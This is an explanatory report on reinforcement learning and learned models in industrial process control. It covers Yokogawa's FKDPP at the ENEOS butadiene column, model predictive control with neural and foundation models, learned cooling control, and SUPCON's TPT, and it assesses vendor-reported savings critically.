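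Yokogawa (2022) classifies its own plant AI by where the output goes. One type sets the manipulated variable directly, another sets setpoints for existing PID or APC, and a third proposes setpoints to operators. These correspond to the direct output, setpoint and recommendation grades on the five-grade scale.

### How FKDPP learns to move a valve

The learned controller in Yokogawa's products comes from an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), which already had a version for robots called Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (KDPP). According to Yokogawa and NAIST's *プラントの自動最適化運転に活用可能な強化学習技術を開発* (2018), ordinary reinforcement learning needed far too many trials for a real plant.

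In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes an action, observes the new state of the equipment and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more reward.

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies KDPP to a training rig with three water tanks. Water runs from tank 3 through tank 2 into tank 1, and a single valve sets the flow into tank 3. The task is to keep tank 1 at 30 per cent full, which is awkward to do by hand because water from the valve takes a while to reach it.

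- The state consists of six readings: the three levels, the flow in the main pipe, the flow in a second pipe that imitates disturbances, and the valve position.
- The action is a change in the valve position of −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points, once every two seconds.
- The reward is R = 0.1 · (30 − |L − 30|), where L is the level in tank 1. It reaches 3.0 at the target and falls to 2.0 when the level is 10 points off in either direction.

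An agent that only looked at the next reward would do badly here, since opening the valve has no effect on tank 1 for some time. The agent therefore estimates the value of a state, which includes the rewards that follow later:

V*(s) = max over π of Σₐ π(a|s) · Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) · [ r + γ V*(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, T is the probability of landing in state s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ were 0.95, a reward 20 steps (40 seconds) ahead would count for 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of its size.

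#### Penalising large policy changes

Early estimates of value are poor because they rest on little data. An agent that switches at once to whichever action looks best will often switch to a bad one, then back again, and waste trials. KDPP limits this. Takami and colleagues measure the distance between the old and new policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the update balances expected reward against that distance. One can write the balance as choosing π to maximise

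Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − (1/η) · Σₐ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and η sets how cheap it is to change. The solution has a simple form:

π_new(a|s) is proportional to π_old(a|s) · exp( η · Q(s,a) )

Suppose the five valve moves each start with a probability of 20 per cent, and η is 0.5. In the first batch of data, the estimated value of +3 is two units above the rest. Without the penalty, the policy would switch to choosing +3 every time. With the penalty, the weight of +3 rises by a factor of e, and its probability rises to 40 per cent. A second batch with the same result raises it to 65 per cent, and a third to 83. If the second batch instead shows +3 two units below the rest, the probability returns to 20 per cent, so the misleading first batch has done little harm.

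#### Estimating values from few samples

The agent also needs some way to store Q. A table would not work, because almost every cell would stay empty. Dividing each of the six readings into ten ranges gives a million possible states, and the whole experiment had only 6,000 steps (30 trials of 200).

A kernel method fills the gaps by similarity. It estimates the value of a new state as a weighted sum over states the agent has already visited:

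Q(s,a) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(a) · k(s, sᵢ), for example with k(s, sᵢ) = exp( −|s − sᵢ|² / 2σ² )

The kernel k is 1 when two states are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. An agent that has seen tank 1 at 24 and 26 per cent can therefore estimate what happens at 25. The calculation grows with the data, and comparing 6,000 states with each other needs a matrix with 36 million entries. For a whole simulated plant, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) therefore uses the Fast-food approximation, which replaces the comparisons with a fixed number of quickly computed random features. With 500 features, 24 inputs and 5 actions, a plain version of the calculation needs about 14,500 multiplications, which take 0.7 milliseconds on the PLC in the timing example.

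#### What the water tanks showed

Takami and colleagues ran the learning on a Yokogawa controller using real tanks. The learning took about four hours. They repeated the experiment ten times for each of two settings and compared both settings with a PID loop.

| Controller | Time to settle (seconds) | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 | 29.96 |
| KDPP, one set of readings per step | Did not settle reliably | 26.56 ± 11.95 |
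| KDPP, four sets of readings per step | 82 | 31.36 ± 1.49 |

The four sets of readings probably helped because they show how fast each level is changing, which a single set can't. With them, the agent learned to open the valve wide and begin closing it before the level reached 30 per cent, so it hardly overshot.

PID's average level was still closer to the target, off by 0.04 points compared with 1.36 for the learned controller. The learned policy has no equivalent of PID's integral term, which removes steady error. The reward also does little to discourage such error, because a level of 31.36 still earns 2.86 out of a possible 3.0. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID loop by the 1942 Ziegler–Nichols method, which often gives a fast response with considerable overshoot. More careful tuning might have narrowed the learned controller's lead on other measures.

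### Why the algorithm factors its actions

Five moves are few enough for one valve. With four valves and five moves each, the number of combinations is 5 · 5 · 5 · 5 = 625, and with ten valves it is nearly ten million. An agent that treats every combination as a separate action has to learn about each one. Factoring splits the policy into one part per valve:

π(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | s) = π₁(a₁|s) · π₂(a₂|s) · π₃(a₃|s) · π₄(a₄|s)

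The agent now has 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 moves to evaluate. In 6,000 steps spread evenly, it would try each combination of four valve moves about 10 times but each individual move 1,200 times, because every step gives evidence about all four valves. With ten valves, it would have only 50 moves to evaluate.

A policy split by device loses the ability to plan moves jointly. Suppose two valves feed the same tank, the level is low, and opening either one by 3 points would fix it. If each part of the policy considers only its own valve, both open and the tank gets twice the water it needed. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a patent by Yokogawa and NAIST, describes some ways to reduce this problem. Each agent may control a single device and learn separately, but several can share the same sensor readings, and an agent's state can include the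 settings of devices that other agents control. An agent can then react to the other valves' current positions, but it doesn't know how they will move in the same step, so the agents have to correct some conflicts over the next few steps.

Yokogawa and NAIST reported the first demonstration in 2018. They said the algorithm controlled four interacting valves at once, the same number as in the patent's drawing, in the distillation section of a simulated vinyl acetate plant, and did far better than existing control systems or people. Their announcement gives no figures. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* later reported that the Fast-food version had learned a stable policy for the same kind of plant, without a model of the process, and made more product.

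A reinforcement learner that needs fewer trials can still take a lot of work to set up. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a follow-up on the vinyl acetate simulator, observes that people spend much of the setup time adjusting parameters by trial and error. It proposes an update that keeps improving the policy even when those parameters are badly chosen. Yokogawa's commercial version hides many of the settings so that people who aren't AI specialists can use it, but the company states that its learning tool doesn't guarantee the best control model.

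### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene, the main raw material, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column can run partly on free waste heat and partly on steam, which costs money. Because heat boils liquid away, a change in the heat supply tends to disturb the liquid level, and an unsteady level harms the product. Rain or snow can quickly upset the balance.

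Two valves govern this trade-off. In Yokogawa's *A "world's first" is now routine*, the staff recount that they had tried and failed to automate them with the DCS and with APC. Operators therefore adjusted both by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials.

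The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa used the column's design information to model it in a plant simulator, and the team also used data from the running plant. FKDPP then learned by trial and error on the simulator, where flooding the column did no damage. Engineers compared the resulting control policy with past operating data, including how it would have acted during past problems. They trained it further whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

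For the next six months the model proposed valve settings from live data, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This is a much better test than old records, because the plant responds to the accepted settings. It does not fully test autonomous control, since operators reject the settings they dislike, and those may be the ones that most need testing.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model set both valves itself. Control Global reports that it ran for those 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds of changes in that time. One manager got several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff think operators had missed these moves partly because a person can't work two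 valves at the same time.

The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the test resumed afterwards. After almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. The system had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C between winter and summer. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in use for more than four years, with no problems that ENEOS traced to the model. Staff say it keeps the level within 5 per cent of target and that they would like 2 per cent.

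Yokogawa's accounts are not quite consistent about how well one model worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later customer story, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the evidence that the model can keep working in a modified plant is weaker than the announcement suggests.

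#### The 40 per cent saving

The most quoted result is a cut of about 40 per cent in steam use and in the carbon dioxide emitted to produce that steam. Every published figure for this column comes from its operator or the company that sold the controller. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's article.

The comparison is with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement limits it to the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than all the steam the column uses. If a column used 10 tonnes an hour, 4 of them to hold the level, a 40 per cent cut in that portion would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16 per cent of the total. The announcement gives no tonnages, so the actual share of total steam saved is unknown.

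The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from that of automation in general. Operators who visit a valve every 15 minutes will sensibly keep some extra steam flowing as a margin, and any controller that monitored the column continuously could cut that margin. The staff's failed attempts with APC are some evidence that FKDPP itself made a difference, though nobody has published how hard they tried or what kind of model they used. A stronger test would have alternated weekly between the learned controller and a newly designed conventional one over a season.

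The controller's four years in use are more convincing than the percentage, because a plant has little reason to leave an unreliable controller on a product column that long. However, this is only one column and two valves, and the "world first" label rests on Yokogawa's own survey of AI that directly changes manipulated variables in chemical plants.

### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has applied the method to a larger process. According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa announced on 29 October 2025 that it was deploying several coordinated agents at the Fadhili gas plant in three phases. The agents control the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas.

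Such a unit normally has two linked columns. In the absorber, an amine solution takes up the acid gases. In the regenerator, steam heats the solution to drive off the gases, and pumps return the solution to the absorber. Circulating less solution saves steam and electricity, but circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the product. If the regenerator gets too little steam, the returning solution can take up less gas, so the absorber needs more solution. An agent that controlled only the regenerator could therefore save steam there but raise costs elsewhere by more. Factoring leaves this sort of conflict unresolved, which is presumably why the agents at Fadhili have to coordinate.

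Early measurements put the savings at 10 to 15 per cent of amine and steam and about 5 per cent of electricity. These figures are preliminary, pending a detailed evaluation, and Le Fil IA gives no baseline for them. They are lower than the 40 per cent from Yokkaichi, but this does not show that the method works less well on a bigger unit. If Fadhili already had good automatic control, a 10 per cent saving could have been harder to achieve there. A percentage point of steam is also likely to be worth much more at a large gas plant than on a single butadiene column.

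### AI Control as a standard block in CENTUM

Until late 2026, a plant that wanted FKDPP had to add hardware or software to its control system. Yokogawa's product list for the 2022 test includes Exaopc, a package that exchanges data between a DCS and other software, which suggests that the model ran on a separate computer and sent its valve settings to the DCS. From February 2023, customers could buy the algorithm for the e-RT3 Plus, a separate controller.

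CENTUM R7.02 moved the learned controller into the DCS itself. Le Fil IA describes AI Control as a block that runs in the field controller alongside the PID loops. Training still takes place elsewhere, on a simulator, and the plant's owner evaluates the model before putting it into service. The block then uses the trained model to calculate the outputs, and operators monitor it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

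Moving the calculation into the field controller removes a computer and a network link from the loop, either of which can fail or cause delays. The learned controller also comes with the system, so a plant manager no longer has to approve a special integration project to get one. For a technology with one long-running public example, this may matter more than any improvement to the algorithm.

It doesn't remove most of the work needed at Yokkaichi. Somebody still has to build a simulator that behaves like the plant, decide what the reward should measure, and watch the model's proposals long enough to trust them. The tool that Yokogawa sells for the e-RT3 builds simulators with one input and one output, and the company asks customers with several of each to get in touch.

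A familiar screen could also mislead operators, because a learned block looks like a PID loop on the display. When a level rises above its setpoint, an operator knows roughly how a PID loop will respond but can't predict a learned block's response in the same way, as the phone calls at Yokkaichi showed.

Yokogawa has supplied approximately 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries over more than 50 years, according to AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026). Learned control could be used widely, but less widely than this total suggests, because plants have surely retired many of the older systems, others will not upgrade for years, and most loops in the rest do not need a learned controller.

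The same article covers the Universal Autonomous Control System, a PLC for small and medium-sized plants that Yokogawa launched on 26 November 2026, a week after R7.02. "Autonomous" refers to functions that detect hardware faults and recover stored data, and it isn't a learned controller. The main features AZoRobotics lists are robust hardware, security and support for open standards. Engineers program the system in the standard PLC languages. It supports OPC UA, a common format for exchanging plant data, so an owner could still connect it to a model on another machine.

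### The case for leaving working PID loops alone

ENEOS Materials planned to keep PID and APC wherever they worked well, Sakura said in a talk reported by Control Global. From the whole plant, the team chose one column, after looking for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators, had a clear objective and useful data, and offered enough improvement in stability, quality or energy use to justify the effort.

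The reasons are mostly practical. An engineer who finds a PID loop oscillating can usually retune it within hours, and can use long-established mathematics to predict when it will become unstable. The project at Yokkaichi took 18 months for two valves. On a steam-flow loop that already settles in five seconds, a learned controller would have almost no room for improvement to justify that kind of effort. Yokogawa itself describes PID as precise when conditions are straightforward, but says it struggles with large disturbances or long delays between a valve's movement and its effect.

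Yokogawa's own comparisons leave some doubt about how often a learned controller beats a well-tuned PID loop. On an experimental furnace, FKDPP settled in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for PID, and overshot less. However, an automatic tuning routine had set the PID constants. As with the water tanks, the test shows an advantage over one quick way of setting up a PID loop. Loops set up this way are common in real plants, but they are not the best that PID can do.

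Many control loops in real plants work poorly. The best-known figures, now more than twenty years old, come from *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002), in which Desborough and Miller, two Honeywell engineers, graded about 26,000 PID controllers. They rated 32 per cent as excellent or acceptable and another 32 per cent as fair or poor. The remaining 36 per cent were running in open loop, without working feedback, as happens when an operator switches a controller to manual.

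A loop can be in manual because of problems that maintenance or an hour of tuning would fix more cheaply than learned control. The valve may stick, which would impair a neural network's control as much as a PID rule's. The transmitter may be unreliable. Somebody may have tuned the loop badly years ago, or switched it to manual during an upset and never switched it back. The case for learned control is strongest where the equipment is sound but a single loop can't control the process well because two valves interact, the effects come late or the goals conflict.

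A count of the loops in manual at any one time can miss some of that work. Yokogawa notes that even where PID and APC are running, experienced operators suspend them and change the outputs themselves when, for example, rain suddenly cools the equipment. A log of operators' actions, sorted by valve, would probably be a better guide to where a learned controller might help, and ENEOS chose its column in a similar way.

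A plant can also add a learned model without replacing its existing control loop. On the e-RT3, Yokogawa's model can write either the output to the equipment or only the setpoint of a PID loop. Writing only the setpoint is usually better when the loop follows its setpoint well but the setpoint is often wrong.

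## Learned optimisers in supervisory control

Software has been writing setpoints in oil refineries since around 1980, mostly through model predictive control (MPC), which plant engineers often call advanced process control (APC). An MPC controller forecasts how the process would respond to various changes and makes the one with the best predicted result. According to lecture slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, there are tens of thousands of MPC installations, mostly in oil and petrochemicals. Automatic setpoints are already routine in these plants, so a learned model at Level 2 only changes how the software chooses them.

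### One step of model predictive control

The controller works in a cycle, which might take ten minutes on the distillation column:

1. It forecasts the product's impurity for the next half hour, assuming the steam setpoint stays where it is.
2. It calculates the setpoint changes that minimise a cost while keeping every variable within its limits.
3. It sends only the first of these changes to the flow controller, waits for new measurements and starts again.

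A simple version of the cost is

J = Σₖ (r − ŷₖ)² + λ · Σⱼ (Δuⱼ)²

Here r is the target, ŷₖ is the forecast k steps ahead, Δuⱼ is the planned change in the setpoint at step j, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. Without the λ term, the controller would often change the setpoint abruptly to remove small errors.

Suppose the bottom product should contain 1.0 per cent impurity, but the feed has just changed. If the steam stays at 10 tonnes an hour, the forecast impurity is 1.2 per cent in ten minutes, 1.4 in twenty and 1.5 in thirty. Earlier tests showed that an extra tonne of steam an hour lowers the impurity by 0.4 percentage points after ten minutes, 0.8 after twenty and 1.0 after thirty. To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller plan a single change Δu, with λ at 0.7:

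J = (0.2 − 0.4Δu)² + (0.4 − 0.8Δu)² + (0.5 − 1.0Δu)² + 0.7Δu²

The minimum is at Δu = 0.90 / 2.50 = 0.36 tonnes an hour. With λ = 0, the minimum would be at 0.50, which would cancel the whole forecast error. If an engineer has limited changes to 0.30 per cycle, the controller sends 0.30, and the setpoint becomes 10.3.

Ten minutes later, the analyser reads 1.10 per cent impurity instead of the forecast 1.08. The controller adds the 0.02 difference to its later forecasts and solves the problem again. If the disturbance levels off at 1.5 per cent, the next change is 0.19 tonnes an hour. This regular correction lets MPC work with a fairly rough model, provided the model gets the direction of each effect right.

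Most industrial MPC models already come from data. Engineers step each setpoint up and down in a plant test and fit a model to the response, usually with straight-line effects like those in the example. Many plants also run a slower layer above MPC, called real-time optimisation (RTO), which uses prices and a model of steady operation to choose MPC's targets. Neural networks and other learned models can replace the process model or set the economic targets, or a learned policy can replace the whole calculation.

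### A learned process model inside MPC

In a linear model, an extra tonne of steam has the same effect at every load, which is untrue of a column close to flooding. A neural network can represent how the effect changes with load. Time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many kinds of measurement records, can forecast a new process from its recent history without being fitted to it, so they might also make a plant test unnecessary.

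A model that forecasts accurately can still fail when used for control. Suppose operators have always added steam when impurity rose. The column's records then show high steam and high impurity together, and a model trained on them could learn that steam raises impurity. Its forecasts would be good for as long as the operators kept their habits. But an MPC controller using this model would cut the steam when impurity rose, which would raise the impurity further, and it would keep cutting until the steam reached its lower limit.

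Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, measured this problem on simulated houses with heat pumps. They simulated each house several times with the same weather and starting state, changing only the temperature of the water the heat pump supplied. They then calculated the response gain, which is the forecast difference in room temperature between runs divided by the simulated difference. If hotter water warms the room by 1.0 degree in the simulation and the model forecasts 0.2, the gain is 0.2.

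Given data from 21 days of routine operation, the foundation model Chronos-2 forecast the room temperature very well, but its forecasts hardly responded to changes in the water temperature (a low gain). Longer routine records made the forecasts more accurate without raising the gain. The gain came close to 1 only after a long period in which the water temperature had varied widely at random, which uses extra energy and makes the room less comfortable. With enough data, a simple linear model usually estimated the effect of the heating better than Chronos-2.

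An MPC controller that used the unresponsive forecast and penalised energy use would turn the heating down as far as its limits allowed, since the forecast would not show the rooms getting cold. The closed-loop tests, on 17 simulated houses, went much better. Starting from two days of routine data, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 with extra inputs for past heating scored about 61 per cent better than the linear model on a combined measure of energy use and discomfort. With five days of data, the linear model was much stronger and the advantage fell to 18 per cent. Amria and colleagues suspect that the controller's own actions supplied the variation missing from the routine data. Their planner also had to stay within 5 degrees of the range a conventional controller used, which probably prevented the worst mistakes.

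Optimisation adds a risk because it tends to select settings whose power use the model underestimates. If 1,000 settings all use 100 kilowatts, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 kilowatts, the lowest forecast will be about 84 kilowatts. The model may be right on average and still underestimate the chosen setting's power use by 16 kilowatts.

These errors are usually largest where the model has little data. If the column has always run on 9 to 11 tonnes of steam an hour, its records contain almost no information about how it behaves at 13. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, describes a common remedy, which is to confine plans to a region around the training data. Its own method lets a robot leave this region when it has to, with wider safety margins where the model is likely to be wrong. A plant can usually stay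 inside the region, but it will then miss any savings outside it.

### A learned economic target above MPC

If the learned model only supplies targets to MPC, the existing controller still handles the limits and the minute-by-minute corrections. The Smart APC Supervisor, an optimiser that works this way, coordinates several APC applications and solves nonlinear problems that ordinary linear programming handles poorly, according to Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control*. One module groups similar periods of operation and detects when the plant moves from one group to another. Another predicts process behaviour with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

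The combined prediction of several decision trees becomes flat outside their data, because each tree gives the same answer for every input beyond the last value at which it splits. For a column with records up to 11 tonnes of steam an hour, the predicted purity would be the same at 13 tonnes as at 11. This error is fairly harmless, since the extra steam appears to bring no benefit. The error is worse when the trees predict a flat cost or risk that actually keeps rising.

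A bad target can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the upper layer gives purity too much weight and sets a target of 0.8 per cent impurity when customers pay for 1.0, MPC will hold 0.8 accurately. The column will then waste steam every hour without breaking a limit or triggering an alarm.

In many plants, people still do this upper layer's job. Chai Tianyou, a control researcher at Northeastern University in China, said in a 2026 talk that engineers usually choose setpoints from experience, so the same production line performs differently under different staff. 中国科学报's *中国工程院院士柴天佑* (2026) reports the talk and describes his team's system for furnaces that melt magnesia at up to 3,000°C. Operators used to watch the current for ten hours straight because the plant pays heavy fines if it exceeds its power limit. In the new system, a cloud model forecasts the furnace's power seven steps ahead,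 and controllers near the furnace regulate the current.

The newspaper reports that the squared tracking error fell by 65.3 per cent, which is plausible for better control. It also reports that energy use per tonne fell by 60 to 80 per cent, but gives no baseline. A reduction that large is hard to believe, since heating and melting the magnesia takes a lot of energy under any controller.

### A learned policy in place of the optimisation

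The optimisation in model predictive control (MPC) can take too long when the equipment is fast or the processor is small. Engineers can instead run the MPC on a large number of example states, record the control actions it computes and train a network to imitate them.

A network that imitates an MPC runs faster than the MPC but is harder to change later. An engineer can alter λ in an MPC while it is running, whereas changing the network requires generating a new dataset and training again, as *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) points out. Its proposed design therefore adds a second controller to compensate for differences between model and plant, and a safety filter to enforce the limits.

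The network's error can sometimes be bounded mathematically. Suppose the network's output is within 0.02 tonnes an hour of the MPC's at every training point, and neither output changes by more than 0.5 tonnes an hour per percentage point of impurity. At a state 0.05 percentage points from the nearest training point, the two outputs can then differ by at most 0.02 + (0.5 + 0.5) · 0.05 = 0.07 tonnes an hour. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) builds its guarantees from bounds of this kind. The guarantees also require disturbances to stay within a known size, which they may exceed in a real plant.

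Reinforcement learning can train a policy without an MPC to copy, as FKDPP did for the butadiene column. The policy can find moves that no existing controller makes, but engineers have no reference controller to check it against.

### From Google's data centres to other buildings

The best-known examples of learned supervisory control come from cooling. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40 per cent. At that stage the system recommended settings and people applied them. In 2018 Google let a later version control the cooling directly, under the supervision of its operators.

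In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied a similar algorithm at a university campus and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls. Both sites have a chiller plant, a set of large refrigeration machines that make cold water for air conditioning. Cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more fan power but lets the chillers use less power, and the best balance depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

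#### How the agent chose its settings

Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. At one site the settings included the water temperature of each chiller (40 to 52°F), the flow of cooling water (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute), and the number of pumps and towers in use. The agent generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks then predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each combination, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits.

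The ten networks started from different random weights, so they tended to disagree where data was scarce, and the agent treated this disagreement as uncertainty. It normally added the standard deviation of the predictions to the predicted power and picked the combination with the lowest total. For example, if combination A had a predicted power of 400 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 30, and combination B had 410 with a standard deviation of 5, the totals were 430 and 415, and the agent picked B. In 5 per cent of cases it explored by subtracting the deviation instead, which gave 370 for A and 405 for B and made A more likely to be picked. It also discarded any combination for which the predicted value plus the deviation exceeded a limit. Adding the deviation reduces the risk of picking a setting only because a prediction error makes it look good.

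Hand-written rules, rather than the networks, decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead.

Predictions from early versions of the model barely depended on the settings. The building's existing rules had used the same few settings repeatedly, so the networks could predict power from the weather and the load alone. The project ran into this problem on real equipment four years before Amria and colleagues measured it in simulated houses. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests based on known effects, such as the extra power from running two chillers when one would do. They also removed most of the inputs and trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, although the existing rules had produced about ten times as much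 data.

#### What the trials measured

The learned agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The agent used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. It kept the measured conditions within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

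This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with manual control at Yokkaichi, because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. The rule-based controller had just been retuned for the project, so savings could be larger in an ordinary building. But the agent saved most in cool weather and at low load, and both trials took place between seasons, so savings over a full year with a hot summer might be smaller.

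The agent also learned to work around a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer. The agent set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main supply to its limit of 45°F. An operator who saw only the chiller's setpoint might have thought it violated the limit. The workaround saves energy if the main supply thermometer is right, but if that thermometer is the faulty one, the building gets water that is too warm.

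The agent's outputs, which Luo and colleagues call "recommendations", are setpoints and on/off commands on the five-grade scale because the building's system accepted them without human approval once an operator had switched on AI control. An operator could also switch AI control off, and the building automatically returned to its old rules if the agent found no acceptable settings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two trials as reinforcement learning but describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes Google's data centres because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The difference between the two methods is small in this case. Luo and colleagues' agent forecasts a short period and searches for the best action, as MPC does, but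 it plans no later moves and retrains every day on the results of its own decisions.

### Closed-loop systems on the market

Several companies now sell learned supervisory control. Siemens offers a package that adds MPC to a DCS to optimise setpoints continuously, and lists "closed-loop AI" among its services. Imubit's optimisation software for process plants uses reinforcement learning to adjust DCS setpoints in real time. In the rollout Imubit describes, the model only makes recommendations for one or two weeks before the plant's management authorises closed-loop control. The recommendation stage took six months at Yokkaichi. Two weeks could be enough for a unit that already has a good MPC to fall back on, but a plant will see few rare upsets and no change of season in that time.

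The Chinese company 深度智控 (Shendu Zhikong), founded in 2018, optimises cooling and other energy systems in data centres and factories. Its founder, Li Hui, told a newspaper that the company trains its networks together with physical models (*深度智控：为工业装上自主决策“AI大脑”*, 经济参考报, 2026). The physics limits what the networks can predict, which should help where a plant has few sensors. It could also reduce the problems with routine data, because an energy balance fixes the direction of some effects regardless of the operators' habits.

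Li says that in 2021 a large internet company wanted to make a data centre at least 10 per cent more efficient than its existing AI optimisation had. 深度智控 forecast a gain of at least 21 per cent, and the test showed 22 to 28 per cent after a 17-day project that ran from connecting the data to running the control. If efficiency here means cooling per unit of electricity, this means 18 to 22 per cent less electricity for the same cooling. Such a large improvement on an earlier AI system would be impressive, but 17 days leaves little time for measurement, and Li describes no test design like the alternating days in Luo and colleagues' trials.

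The customer later invested in the company, so it evidently found the result convincing, but it now also has an interest in the company's success. In 2025, 深度智控 released two standard products, DeepBot and DeepChip, for smaller systems and single machines. In September 2026 it announced a funding round of several hundred million yuan that included Aramco. Li describes the control as closed-loop, which suggests at least the setpoint grade. The newspaper does not name the variables that the software writes, which could be water temperatures, pump speeds or something else.

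### SUPCON's TPT and the Autonomous Operating Plant

SUPCON, a control-system maker in Hangzhou, has the most ambitious plans for learned control at Level 2. Its Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT) uses the type of neural network behind language models but works on plant measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The company's founder, Jian Chu, is more cautious than its marketers, writing in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry* that applications of TPT "have shown a possibility" that AI could replace software for advanced process control (APC) and real-time optimisation (RTO).

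Most industrial AI in China still stops at alarms and dashboards, according to 顾 (2026), in *拆解工业AI落地的三个关键命题*, a largely favourable newspaper article about SUPCON. It gives these results for TPT:

| Project | Reported result | Measured or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-exchanger network at the Zhenhai refinery | Benefit of about 40 million yuan a year, including 15 million in fuel gas | Expected |
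| Ethane cracking at a petrochemical company | Furnace heat-up time 36.8 per cent shorter; ethylene yield of one furnace up 0.373 per cent | Presented as achieved |
| The same ethane cracker | Benefit of more than 15 million yuan a year | Expected |
| Scheduling of renewable power at Datang Duolun | 151,700 tonnes less coal a year | Expected |

The Zhenhai project simulated a network of heat exchangers and proposed changes to it, neither of which requires access to live setpoints. The shorter heat-up time suggests control more strongly, but operators could also have achieved it by following the model's advice.

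The Autonomous Operating Plant (AOP) goes further by connecting TPT to SUPCON's Universal Control System (UCS). 顾 describes a closed loop that detects a problem, assesses it, decides what to do and acts. BriefGlance's *SUPCON Charts Course for 'Zero-Touch' Autonomous Industrial Plants* adds that an optimisation layer called AIO uses TPT's output to feed decisions directly back into the UCS. These descriptions support the setpoint grade or higher. They don't specify which setpoints AIO writes, how often, or within what range, so it's unclear whether AIO adjusts a few economic targets or a large part of the plant.

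The main reference plant is Hubei Xingrui, part of the chemicals group Xingfa. After AOP went into service, the plant's planned staff fell from 260 to 80, its accident rate fell by 80 per cent and its unplanned shutdowns by 90 per cent, while the benefit from production rose by 1 to 3 per cent. The article doesn't give the number of accidents or shutdowns before the change, so an 80 per cent drop could mean five accidents becoming one. A project of this size normally also brings new instruments and working practices, and ordinary automation could account for much of the staff reduction. The 1 to 3 per cent gain is the figure most likely to reflect better setpoints, and it is in the range one might expect from a conventional APC project.

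SUPCON's recent announcements claim less authority for its AI. According to 中财网's *中控技术工业AI落地提速 赋能流程工业智能化升级* (2026), the results the company published in October 2026 include a 50 per cent reduction in alarms and early warnings that were more than 95 per cent accurate. Both results concern reporting. That month, the company's chairman said its industrial AI was still in commercial rollout, according to 第一财经's *中控技术：将继续推进TPT大模型在各行业的场景落地* (2026).

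According to Sina Finance's *价值对话* (2026), TPT is in use in hundreds of projects, and industrial AI brought in 619 million of SUPCON's 5.506 billion yuan of revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, or about 11 per cent. The company has also installed more than 100,000 control systems, according to 中财网's *中控技术TPT开启自主运行新范式 工业AI成第二成长曲线* (2026). It could therefore spread closed-loop AI quickly if customers wanted it. The industrial AI revenue is not broken down into closed-loop control, monitoring and advice.

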